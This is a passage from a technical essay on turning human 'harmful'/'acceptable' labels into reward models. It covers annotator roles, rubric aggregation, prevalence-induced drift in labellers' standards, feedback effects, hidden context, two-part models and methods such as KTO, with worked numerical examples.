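| Evidence about a community | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | The community's standards |
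| Authority | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | A decision about what the standard should be |

The roles also call for different ways of checking and combining labels. Coyne argues that testing annotators against the designers' own answers makes sense for extension, but not when the annotators represent a community or exercise authority. For example, suppose every forum labeller has a fixed, sharp standard, so that 31% always call the mocking comment harmful. If the designers consider it harmful and use it as a test item, they will reject the other 69%. The remaining labellers will agree perfectly about the comment, but their labels will no longer reflect the forum's standard.

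Researchers on OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which Coyne classifies as extension, used such a test to select annotators, setting a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with their own labels. Yet the overall instructions to annotators were to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without specifying whose standard to apply. Coyne calls the likely result fragmentation, in which some annotators apply company policy, others follow their own views, and others guess what the public thinks. The reward model then learns from an unplanned mixture of standards.

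A developer can avoid some of this by asking separate questions. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into dimensions and choosing the right role for each. Experts might judge whether medical advice is accurate, while a representative group judges how much risk is acceptable. The combined answers may not match the overall verdict that either group would have given.

### Rubrics that combine factual checks

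Rubric-based rewards apply the same shortcut to training language models. A rubric is a list of checks, such as "Does the response insult the user?" or "Does it include a safety warning?" A grader, often another language model, answers each one, and a fixed formula turns the answers into a reward. The yes/no principles in *RLBFF* can serve as such checks. Coyne describes an earlier version at DeepMind, where annotators judged whether a response broke particular rules, including one against giving financial advice.

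The formula contains a standard too. Suppose that 31% of labellers say yes to each of three checks on a comment, independently of their other answers. The comment can then come out as clearly acceptable or clearly harmful, depending on the formula:

| Formula, applied to each labeller's answers | Labellers for whom the comment fails |
|---|---|
| Fails if any check is positive | 67% |
| Fails if at least two are positive | 23% |
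| Fails only if all three are positive | 3% |

If the same 31% of labellers said yes on every check, all three formulas would give 31%. So the result also depends on how the checks are correlated, which the separate percentages don't measure.

The result also depends on whether the developer combines the checks or the labellers' votes first. If the developer applies the "any check" formula to each labeller's answers, the comment fails for two-thirds of the labellers. But if the developer first takes a majority vote on each check, all three come out negative and the comment passes. Philosophers who study group decisions call this conflict the discursive dilemma. No labeller has been inconsistent, so better labellers wouldn't remove it.

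Balagopalan and colleagues' experiment in effect tested a three-item rubric with people as graders, and the rubric was too strict in all four settings. A developer can run the same comparison on her own rubric by asking a separate group for overall verdicts on a sample of responses. If the rubric is too strict by a constant amount, she can change the cutoff for failing. If responses with equal totals receive very different verdicts, the rubric omits something people care about or weights it wrongly, and changing the cutoff won't help. Fitting the weights to the overall verdicts would improve the match, but the weights would then reflect the labellers' standard, which the rubric was supposed to exclude.

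### When harmful items become rare

Even when the question stays the same, people's standards can shift as they work. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, asked 84 Harvard students to act as an ethics board and approve or reject 240 short research proposals. Other people had already rated how ethical each proposal was, which gave the researchers a measure independent of the students' verdicts. The share of unethical proposals stayed at a third for one group of students and fell from a third to about 4% for the other.

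As unethical proposals became rare, students in the second group began to reject more of the ambiguous ones. A typical ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant as a natural remedy for itching when it would make them itch. Students in the first group were just as likely to reject ambiguous proposals at the end as at the start.

The effect was hard to prevent. In other experiments, people judged whether dots on a scale from purple to blue were blue. When blue dots became rare, people called more of the purplish dots blue. This happened even when Levari and colleagues warned people that blue dots would become rarer, and when the researchers told people to be consistent and paid them for it. It also happened when the change was sudden. When blue dots became more common, the effect reversed, and people called fewer dots blue.

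Such a shift isn't always a mistake. The paper notes that a shopper who finds few yellow bananas should start counting speckled ones as ripe, but a police officer in a peaceful town shouldn't start treating jaywalking as assault. The comparison class is part of the ordinary meaning of words like "large" or "ripe". But a forum's rule against harmful comments is presumably meant to stay the same when the forum becomes more pleasant.

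For a platform, the shift can hide real progress. Take comments with degrees 0 (mild), 1.5 (borderline) and 3 (severe), with s = 1. In the first month, each kind makes up a third of the queue. Later, after the worst users leave, 60% are mild, 36% borderline and only 4% severe:

| Month | Standard t | "Harmful" verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5 | 50% |
| Later, same standard | 1.5 | 26% |
| Later, stricter standard | 1.0 | 38% |
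| Later, more lenient standard | 2.0 | 16% |

If the standard falls by half a spread as severe comments disappear, the platform sees only about half of the improvement. People's standards sometimes rise instead, as in the last row, and the platform would then overestimate the improvement.

### How feedback reverses the shift

Airport screeners and radiologists tend to miss more weapons and tumours when these are rare, as though they had become more lenient. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, traced the difference between this pattern and the earlier dot results to feedback. They repeated the dot experiment, cutting the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, people again called more of the ambiguous dots blue. When they were told after each answer whether it was right, they called fewer dots blue. Their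 ability to tell blue from purple hardly changed.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people monitor different things depending on whether they get feedback. Without feedback, a labeller can notice only that she now says "harmful" less often, so she may suspect that she has become too lenient and compensate. A labeller who gets feedback sees her mistakes, and when harmful items are rare, most of those mistakes are false alarms.

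Ana catches 84% of harmful comments and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones. If 500 of 1,000 comments are harmful, she misses 80 of them and wrongly flags 80 others. If only 100 are harmful, she misses 16 and wrongly flags 144. She can then cut her total from 160 errors to about 70 by raising her standard by 1.1 spreads. Feedback that treats all errors alike therefore rewards her for raising it, even though she would miss 54 of the 100 harmful comments.

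Feedback also teaches people where the line is. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, people who received no feedback placed the boundary of "blue" at different colours, while those who received it placed the boundary where the researchers did. When a norm is vague, the "right answer" on a borderline comment is whatever the developer has decided, so every correction teaches labelers her standard.

In a second experiment, Lyu and colleagues used a range of bumpy and rounded shapes. People who had first worked with feedback kept their stricter definition of the rare shape in the next session, even though the feedback had stopped.

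Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, found the same persistence outside the laboratory, on a commercial app where people label medical images for prizes. They judged skin lesions in batches of 80, of which either 20% or 50% were cancerous. When people received feedback, a batch with few cancers made them less ready to report cancer in the next batch, and a batch with many made them more ready. Batches without feedback had no clear effect on the next one. The effect of batches with feedback was as strong in the second half of the following batch as in the first, and it didn't depend noticeably on the delay between batches, which could be a day or more.

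In many annotation projects, labellers similarly get feedback during a training round and then work for long stretches without it. If half the training cases are harmful, to show labellers plenty of examples, Wolfe's results suggest that they will start the real work with a stricter standard than if the training mix had matched the real queue.

Without feedback, the direction is less certain. The skin-lesion study found only a slight, statistically insignificant widening at low prevalence. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked novices and medical professionals to spot abnormal white blood cells. With feedback, both groups became less willing to report abnormal cells at low prevalence, though the professionals changed less. Neither group changed much without feedback. The researchers also reviewed earlier work and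 reported that the widening is robust when people have no feedback, don't know how common the target is, and lack a clear reference standard. Harm labelling often meets all three conditions. But if the developer tells labellers that only 5% of comments are harmful, she may make them more lenient even without feedback.

### What the visual search evidence adds

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 effects from 29 publications on visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects. They compared searches in which 40% to 60% of displays contained a target with searches in which at most 30% did:

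| Quantity | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in criterion (negative means less ready to report a target at low prevalence) | −1.80 | −2.14 to −1.46 |
| Difference in sensitivity | 0.13 | −0.11 to 0.37 |
| Addition to the criterion difference from feedback on every trial | −0.97 | −1.86 to −0.08 |
| Addition from feedback after each block of trials | 0.14 | −0.27 to 0.55 |

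People were much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, but their ability to see one did not clearly change. Feedback on every trial enlarged the effect. Feedback after each block made no reliable difference, but all six estimates for this kind of feedback came from a single publication. Reluctance also increased more when prevalence dropped further.

The figure of −1.80 is Hedges' g, which divides the average shift by how much the criterion varies between people, not by s, so it doesn't mean that the standard rose by 1.8 spreads. If people's criteria differed by 0.3 spreads, a g of 1.8 would correspond to a shift of about 0.5 spreads.

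The estimate may also be too large. Smaller studies reported bigger effects, which can happen when weak results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues could also get the data they needed for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying effects. A future study could plausibly find anything from a very large shift (−3.50) to almost none (−0.10).

Harm labelling differs from these search tasks, where each display either contains a target or doesn't, and people can miss the target because they stop looking too soon. A moderator reading a two-line comment has little to search for, and there may be no right answer to give as feedback. When targets are rare, people searching without feedback still tend to become more reluctant to say yes, though less so than people who get feedback. In Levari and colleagues' experiments on colours and ethics, people instead became readier to say yes at low prevalence.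 The experiments on ethics proposals are closer to harm labelling, but they come from one study and students at one university. A developer can't safely assume a shift in either direction, so she needs to measure what her own labellers do.

### Control items that reveal drift

Drift matters for a reward model because the content changes along with the standard. Suppose two insults are equally harmful, but one was popular in the first month and the other became popular later, when severe comments were rare and labellers had become half a spread stricter. Labellers call the old insult harmful 31% of the time and the new one 50%, so a model trained on both months will learn that the new insult is worse. The same could happen between sites. If the children's site has a milder queue than the forum, its moderators might call the mocking comment harmful more often, even though the rules and the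 harm are identical.

Repeated control items can reveal a shift in the standard. The developer adds the same set of comments to the queue every month, unmarked. Their wording and setting stay the same, so their degree of harm should too, at least over a few weeks. If their margins all rise by half a spread, the standard has probably fallen by that amount. If the margins shrink towards zero instead, labellers have become noisier. If only one item's margin moves, that comment may have acquired a new meaning.

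The controls should include borderline comments. If the standard falls by half a spread, a comment with a 50% chance of a positive label rises to 69%, but one at 98% rises only to about 99.5%. The obvious items that many projects use to catch careless workers are therefore almost useless for detecting drift. A developer needs about 100 independent verdicts on borderline controls in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of half a spread, and more than 600 for a shift of 0.2 spreads.

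She also has to keep the labellers comparable. New people who join in the second month may apply a different standard, and people who see the same comments again may repeat their earlier answers from memory, which would hide the drift. She can reduce both problems by using a large pool of controls and showing them to random subsets of long-serving labellers.

Lyu and colleagues propose another use for control items in medicine, which is to give an expert immediate feedback on a few inserted cases with known diagnoses. This might hold the expert's standard steady, though they note that the extra cases add to the workload and that nobody knows how such partial feedback works. On a forum, feedback would also change the standard that the controls are meant to measure. A developer who wants to measure her labellers' threshold should therefore give no feedback on the controls. If she wants to move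 their threshold to match the policy, she can give feedback on a separate set of items.

Preventing drift may be easier than correcting it. In Levari and colleagues' experiments, standards stayed stable when the mix of cases did, but warnings and payments didn't prevent drift when the mix changed. A developer could use a rough classifier to sort comments by likely severity and fill every batch with the same proportions, or wait and shuffle several months of comments into one queue. She still has to choose the proportions, because a batch that is a third severe and one that is 4% severe may produce stable but different standards. The experiments don't show which of the two the forum should adopt.

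## What a reward model learns from verdicts

A developer can train a reward model on the collected verdicts. In the simplest design, a neural network reads a comment and outputs a score z, which the logistic function converts into a probability of "harmful". Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, so each label moves the comment's score in proportion to the label (1 for "harmful", 0 for "acceptable") minus the current probability.

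Suppose the network starts by giving the mocking comment a probability of 50%. Of every 100 forum labels, 31 push the score up by 0.5 and 69 push it down by 0.5, so the score falls. It settles when the probability reaches 31%, because the upward pushes (31 × 0.69) then equal the downward ones (69 × 0.31). With Φ in place of the logistic curve, the score settles at −0.5, the comment's margin on the forum.

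In practice, a comment may have only one label, so the network has to infer the share from similar comments. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin et al., 2024) tried to supply the missing shares for comparisons by having the language model Llama-3 70B judge each pair of responses ten times. When the ten answers agreed, the loss function required a larger gap between the two scores. The correlation between the reward model's predictions and people's estimates of how the public would split rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for prompts with several good answers and stayed at 0.80 for prompts with one correct answer. The test used only 150 pairs and three annotators, and ten answers from one language model may not split the way ten people would.

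### Hidden contexts

If the developer doesn't include each label's site in the training data, the model learns an average share that matches neither site. For the mocking comment, that average is 50% if each site contributes the same number of labels, but 39% if four-fifths of them come from the forum. The score therefore depends partly on how many labels each site contributed.

Pooling can also put comments in the wrong order. Suppose labellers judge the mocking comment (x = 1) only on the forum, and a milder comment (x = 0.5) only on the children's site, where t = 0.5. They label the mocking comment harmful 31% of the time and the milder one 50% of the time, so the model ranks the milder comment as more harmful. Withholding the labellers' identities has the same effect if a strict labeller judges most of the insults and a lenient one judges most of the threats.

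In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call this problem "hidden context", meaning information that affects the labels but that the model doesn't receive. They proved that, with hidden context, a standard reward model trained on comparisons ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating another. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Where the loss is lowest, each response's average predicted win rate equals its actual average win rate, much as the upward and downward pushes on the mocking comment balance, so a response with a higher average win rate must have a higher score.

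Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 to a fifth of the users and −1 to the rest. Its average value is 1.2, but 80% of users prefer an answer without it, so the reward model gives a lower score to the answer that includes it. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone. Verdicts have a similar limit. If a remark is clearly over the threshold for one reader in five and harmless to everyone else, 20% of verdicts will call it a violation, however badly it hurts those readers.

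A hidden difference in standards distorts comparisons less than verdicts, because it cancels when the same labeller judges both items. But in the experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues, labellers differed in the question they were answering, and that difference does not cancel. Half of the comparisons came from people who chose the more helpful response, and half from people who chose the less harmful one. On jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, a reward model trained on both halves preferred the harmful answer in 25% of cases. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons did so in 4% of cases, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness.

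Their remedy is a model that outputs a distribution of scores for each response instead of one number. In one version, the text could explain 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined, which is a correct sign that something is missing. In another version, ranking responses by the bottom 1% of their distributions cut the jailbreak rate to 13%, with little loss of accuracy on helpfulness. Without this ranking method, the same version had a jailbreak rate of 32%, which was worse than the standard model's. However, a wide distribution can't show whether the hidden context changes the harm or the standard.

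Later methods try to recover the hidden groups. *MiCRo* (2025) fits a separate reward function for each group and lets the mix of groups depend on the prompt. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers instead reduce the labels on each pair to a majority vote. For verdicts, that would turn the mocking comment's 31% on the forum into "acceptable", the same label as for a comment at 2%.

### A model in two parts

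If the developer has recorded the site and the labeller for each verdict, she can give the model a separate part for each side of the verdict:

P("harmful") = Φ(f(item) − g(context, labeller)).

Here f estimates the degree x, g estimates the standard t, and s is set to 1. The loss is still cross-entropy: −log Φ(f − g) for a "harmful" verdict and −log(1 − Φ(f − g)) for an "acceptable" one. Because the loss depends only on f − g, it can't separate f from g. They are separated by restricting their inputs, so that f receives only the text and g receives only the site and the labeller. Then f has to give the mocking comment the same score on both sites, and g has to shift every comment on a site by the same amount. If the sites and labellers share enough items to form a connected design, only one constant remains undetermined, and the developer can fix it by setting the forum's standard to zero.

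The restriction assumes that a comment does the same harm on every site. If every comment does the same amount of extra harm to children, the model will mistakenly make the children's site look stricter, and the equal-shift test won't reveal the mistake.

The restriction can also fail without the developer noticing, because the text may reveal which site it came from. If comments on the children's site mention homework and cartoons, and labellers judge each comment only for its own site, f can learn to add a constant to the scores of comments that contain such words. f then captures part of the difference between sites that g is meant to capture. Having people judge the same texts for both sites prevents this, since f gives each text only one score. Similarly, if a labeller judges only threats, the labeller's identity reveals the type of item to g, so the developer should assign items to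 labellers at random.

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, build a similar two-part model for comparisons. They start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO scores a response by how much more likely the model has become to produce it, on a logarithmic scale. Ferrara and colleagues add one number per annotator for how much that person favours a chosen attribute, such as length. They prove that if shared comparisons link the annotators, the labels determine the differences between these numbers but not their average, because adding one unit to everyone's bias towards long answers and subtracting one unit from the real value of length changes no prediction.

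Moving an amount c from the annotators' bias into the reward multiplies the trained language model's odds of giving the long version by e^(c/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. With β = 0.1, moving 0.2 multiplies the odds by 7.4. The developer can keep the original model's rate of long answers or set a target rate. Ferrara and colleagues call this a normative decision, and the labels do not determine it.

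One experiment used 60 simulated annotators who favoured answers signed with certain kinds of names. Ordinary DPO raised the probability of a favoured signature from about one half to 0.96, and the two-part version removed 81% to 95% of that shift. With real annotators, the two-part version removed about half of the increase in answer length. Bias here means any move away from the original model's rate, so these figures don't show that the annotators were wrong to prefer longer answers.

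### When a flexible network breaks the restriction

A developer who doesn't want to assume that harm is the same on every site may give the site as an input to both parts of the model. The labels still can't determine how much of the comment's rise is extra strictness (u) and how much is extra harm to children (d). They only establish that d + u = 1, so the split depends on something other than the labels.

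In many networks that is weight decay, a standard form of regularisation that adds a small penalty for the square of each weight. Suppose one weight stores the site's extra strictness. The extra harm could sit in one weight that applies to all comments, or in separate weights for separate kinds of comment. Among the solutions that fit the labels, the penalty selects the cheapest:

| Where the network stores the extra harm | Penalty proportional to | Extra harm d | Extra strictness u |
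|---|---|---|---|
| One weight for all comments | d² + u² | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One weight for each of 9 kinds of comment | 9d² + u² | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| One weight for each of 1,000 comments | 1,000d² + u² | 0.001 | 0.999 |

All three networks predict the same verdicts. The last one treats mockery as no more hurtful to children than to adults because that explanation is easier for it to learn, so its result isn't evidence that the explanation is true.

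Training speed can also affect where the shared bias ends up. Ferrara and colleagues show that if each annotator has a separate bias parameter, the average bias moves more slowly than it would with its own parameter, by a factor equal to the number of annotators (60 times more slowly with 60 annotators). The language model can then absorb the shared bias first. They therefore prefer to give the average its own parameter, which captured the shared bias in their experiments.

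A developer can relax the restriction by letting individual comments do more or less harm on the children's site, while forcing these deviations to average zero across a fixed set of comments. The model can then learn that a political remark does less harm there, relative to the other comments. It still attributes the average change to the standard, so a weaker form of the assumption remains.

### Moving to a new site

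The two-part model is most useful when a developer opens a new site. Suppose the new site's standard is 0.3 below the general forum's, so t = 1.2. The mocking comment has x = 1, so its margin is −0.2. The model predicts that 42% of labellers will call it harmful, although nobody has judged it on the new site.

The developer has to estimate that 0.3 from new labels. If she uses borderline items whose degrees she already knows, about 160 labels give a standard error of 0.1. Measuring each of 1,000 comments separately to the same precision would take 160,000 labels.

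A model trained only on forum verdicts could make the same prediction by adding 0.3 to every margin. With a two-part model, the developer can also use labels from the children's site, which put more comments on the same scale. The 0.3 could reflect a stricter rule or a more vulnerable audience, and the predicted verdicts would be the same as long as it applies equally to all comments. Noisier labellers on the new site would affect the predictions, and the developer would need some items further from the standard to check for this, because labels on borderline items give hardly any information about s.

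### Why clear cases say little about degree

The figure of 160 holds only for borderline items. At margin 0, raising a comment's degree by 0.1 lifts its share of "harmful" verdicts from 50% to 54%. At margin 3, it lifts the share from 99.87% to 99.90%, which hardly anyone could detect. Statisticians measure this with Fisher information, which for one verdict at margin m is

φ(m)² / (Φ(m)·(1 − Φ(m))),

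where φ is the height of the normal bell curve. The standard error from n labels is one divided by the square root of n times the information.

| Margin | Share of "harmful" verdicts | Information, compared with margin 0 | Labels for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 160 |
| 1 | 84% | 1/1.5 | 230 |
| 2 | 98% | 1/5 | 760 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1/44 | 6,900 |
| 4 | 99.997% | 1/1,100 | 180,000 |

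A similar effect appears in the theory of reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) considers an agent that receives a yes/no label for each segment of its behaviour. A long segment's total reward can be large enough to fall far out on the flat part of the logistic curve. The paper's upper bound on how much the agent loses while learning the rewards grows exponentially with segment length. Learning may be faster than this bound in practice, but shorter segments give a better guarantee.

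A reward model's scores far from the cut-off are therefore mainly extrapolations. Suppose comments that contain an apology tend to be less harmful, and the model has learned to subtract one from the score for each apology. It gives a comment with eight apologies a score of −8. If the comment's true margin is −3, labellers will call it harmful in only about one of 700 verdicts, so the developer is unlikely to notice the five-spread error.

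Reinforcement learning makes this worse, because it trains the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores as least harmful. These outputs move away from borderline cases, where labels are informative, towards extreme scores that have not been tested against any label. Halpern and colleagues point out that strong optimisation can turn a small gap in reward into a large change in the model's outputs. With β = 0.1, an error of 0.5 in the difference between two scores multiplies the odds of producing one output rather than the other by e⁵, or nearly 150.

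The developer can reduce the incentive by rewarding the predicted probability of "acceptable" instead of the score. A text at −3 then gets 99.9% and a text at −8 gets almost 100%, so adding apologies brings little gain. But the curve also flattens at the other end. A cruel insult at +3 and a credible threat at +8 both get almost nothing, so training discourages the threat barely more than the insult.

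She can also collect verdicts that are more informative about extreme items. A comment three spreads above the forum's standard may be borderline for the question "Is this bad enough to ban the author?" A label on that question would then give her 44 times as much information about the comment's degree as a label on the original one. The two known cut-offs in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* help in the same way. She can also have people judge the language model's new outputs between rounds of training. If a text with eight apologies also contains a veiled threat, its true margin may be close to zero, and a few labels would reveal the reward model's mistake.

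### Pass or fail

Developers who use a language model as the judge, as in rubric-based rewards, often reduce its grades to pass or fail before training on them. In *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, Cole (2026) examines the information this loses, treating each pass as a score above a cut-off. A "stretch" multiplies every response's distance from the cut-off by the same positive number, so every response stays on the same side and keeps its verdict. This is the familiar ambiguity about the unit of the scale, except that the spread here is between responses instead of between labellers.

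Cole proves that, for normally distributed scores, a third grade removes the ambiguity, provided that both cut-offs stay fixed. Take a criterion that a response meets fully if it scores above 1 and partly if it scores between 0 and 1, and stretch the scores by 1.5 around the upper cut-off:

| | Average score | Spread | Fully met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.5 | 1 | 31% | 38% | 31% |
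| After | 0.25 | 1.5 | 31% | 26% | 43% |

With pass/fail grades, the pass rate is 31% both times. The middle grade reveals that many near misses have become clear failures.

To test this on real grades, Cole trained language models on mathematics and science problems while another model graded their answers on seven criteria. He stretched the fitted scores on one criterion at a time, which gave 14 cases across the two subjects. With two grades, none of the stretches could be detected. With three grades and 1,024 responses, a statistical test detected a stretch of 1.5 at least 96.5% of the time. That figure is optimistic because the test used the exact distributions before and after the stretch, which a developer would have to estimate. Cole also found that the grading model's cut-offs drifted during training, which weakens the guarantee.

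Even with more grades, a change of style can't be told apart from better answers if it raises every criterion in proportion to how strongly that criterion responds to overall quality. Cole constructed two cases with identical grades in which the implied accuracy differed by 18 percentage points, though his searches found no exact example arising from ordinary training. On a set of medical questions, his model of normal improvement predicted the grades worse than assuming no change. He recommends keeping at least three grades and checking gains against outside evidence.

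*RLBFF*, which turns written feedback into yes/no labels, instead discards the middle grade. It drops the 13.8% of labels marked "partially" because one annotator's "partially" might mean 10% and another's 90%. This is a sound reason, since a third grade helps only if its cut-offs are consistent. But the discarded cases were probably close to the standard, where labels give the most information about degree. The paper's benchmark also keeps only items on which three annotators agreed, so it can't show how well the reward model handles borderline ones.

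### Training directly on thumbs up and thumbs down

Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model on verdicts directly. The best-known is *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024). As in DPO, a response's score r is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the trained model and its probability under the original model. KTO trains the model to increase σ(β(r − z₀)) for responses people marked desirable and σ(β(z₀ − r)) for those they marked undesirable, where σ is the logistic function, β is a scaling constant and z₀ is a reference point.

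The reference point z₀ takes the place of the standard t, but it doesn't come from the labellers. KTO estimates it by pairing each prompt with a response to a different prompt, averaging the scores of these mismatched pairs, and replacing a negative average with zero. z₀ measures how far the language model has moved from the original. If stricter labellers replaced lenient ones, the labels would change, but the formula would have no term for the difference in strictness. The reference point is still useful for training. Removing it lowered accuracy by 4.0 points on a set of mathematics problems and by 3.6 on a set of reasoning tasks.

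KTO also differs from cross-entropy in how it treats surprising labels. If a response scores 5 above the reference point and someone marks it undesirable, cross-entropy pushes the score down with a gradient of magnitude 0.99, while KTO's gradient is only 0.007 (with β = 1). Ethayarajh and colleagues note that this protects the model from mistaken labels, but may also make it ignore hard examples that are labeled correctly.

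Their main experiments had no standard for acceptability. They took pairs of responses and labeled the preferred one desirable and the other undesirable, so even an excellent response was labeled undesirable if the other was better. They call this naive and suggest that a more careful conversion would probably work better. For data with ratings, the simplest method they mention is to pick a threshold, which means the developer sets the standard.

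They also advise giving more weight to whichever label is rarer. With cross-entropy, this weighting changes the standard the model learns. If "harmful" labels count double, the mocking comment's 31% on the forum becomes 47%, as though the forum were about 0.4 spreads stricter.

In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) return to cross-entropy and set the cut-off halfway between the average scores of liked and disliked responses. If those averages are 2 and −1, the cut-off is 0.5. They prove that this loss is never smaller than DPO's, so reducing it also limits DPO's loss. They also address a form of hidden context. If an assistant writes well but codes badly, most of its thumbs down will come from coding prompts, and the model could learn to associate coding itself with failure. The method therefore gives more weight to disliked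 responses whose prompts resemble those of liked responses.

A simple average of all the scores can misplace the halfway point when one label is much more common than the other. With nine disliked responses for every liked one, the average of the scores above would be −0.7 instead of 0.5. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) face this imbalance in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, where they train a model to write like a particular user but have far more text from other people than from that user. They track the average scores of liked and disliked text separately and take the midpoint. They also don't treat all of the other people's text as disliked, because the user would accept much of it. They estimate how much of it overlaps with the user's own writing and subtract that part from the penalty.

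KTO's reference point is still used. For example, *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on it to train models that write code.

A score based on changes in probability has a different zero for every prompt, which makes it hard to bring the labellers' standard into these methods by learning a separate cut-off for each site. If the original model gives a one-word reply 90% of the time, training can raise that reply's score to at most ln(1/0.9), or about 0.1. An equally good reply that the original model gives 1% of the time can reach 4.6. With a cut-off of 0.5, the first reply would count as unacceptable however much people liked it. DPO avoids this problem because the prompt's constant cancels when it compares two replies to the same prompt. For verdicts, a separate reward model with its own item part is safer.
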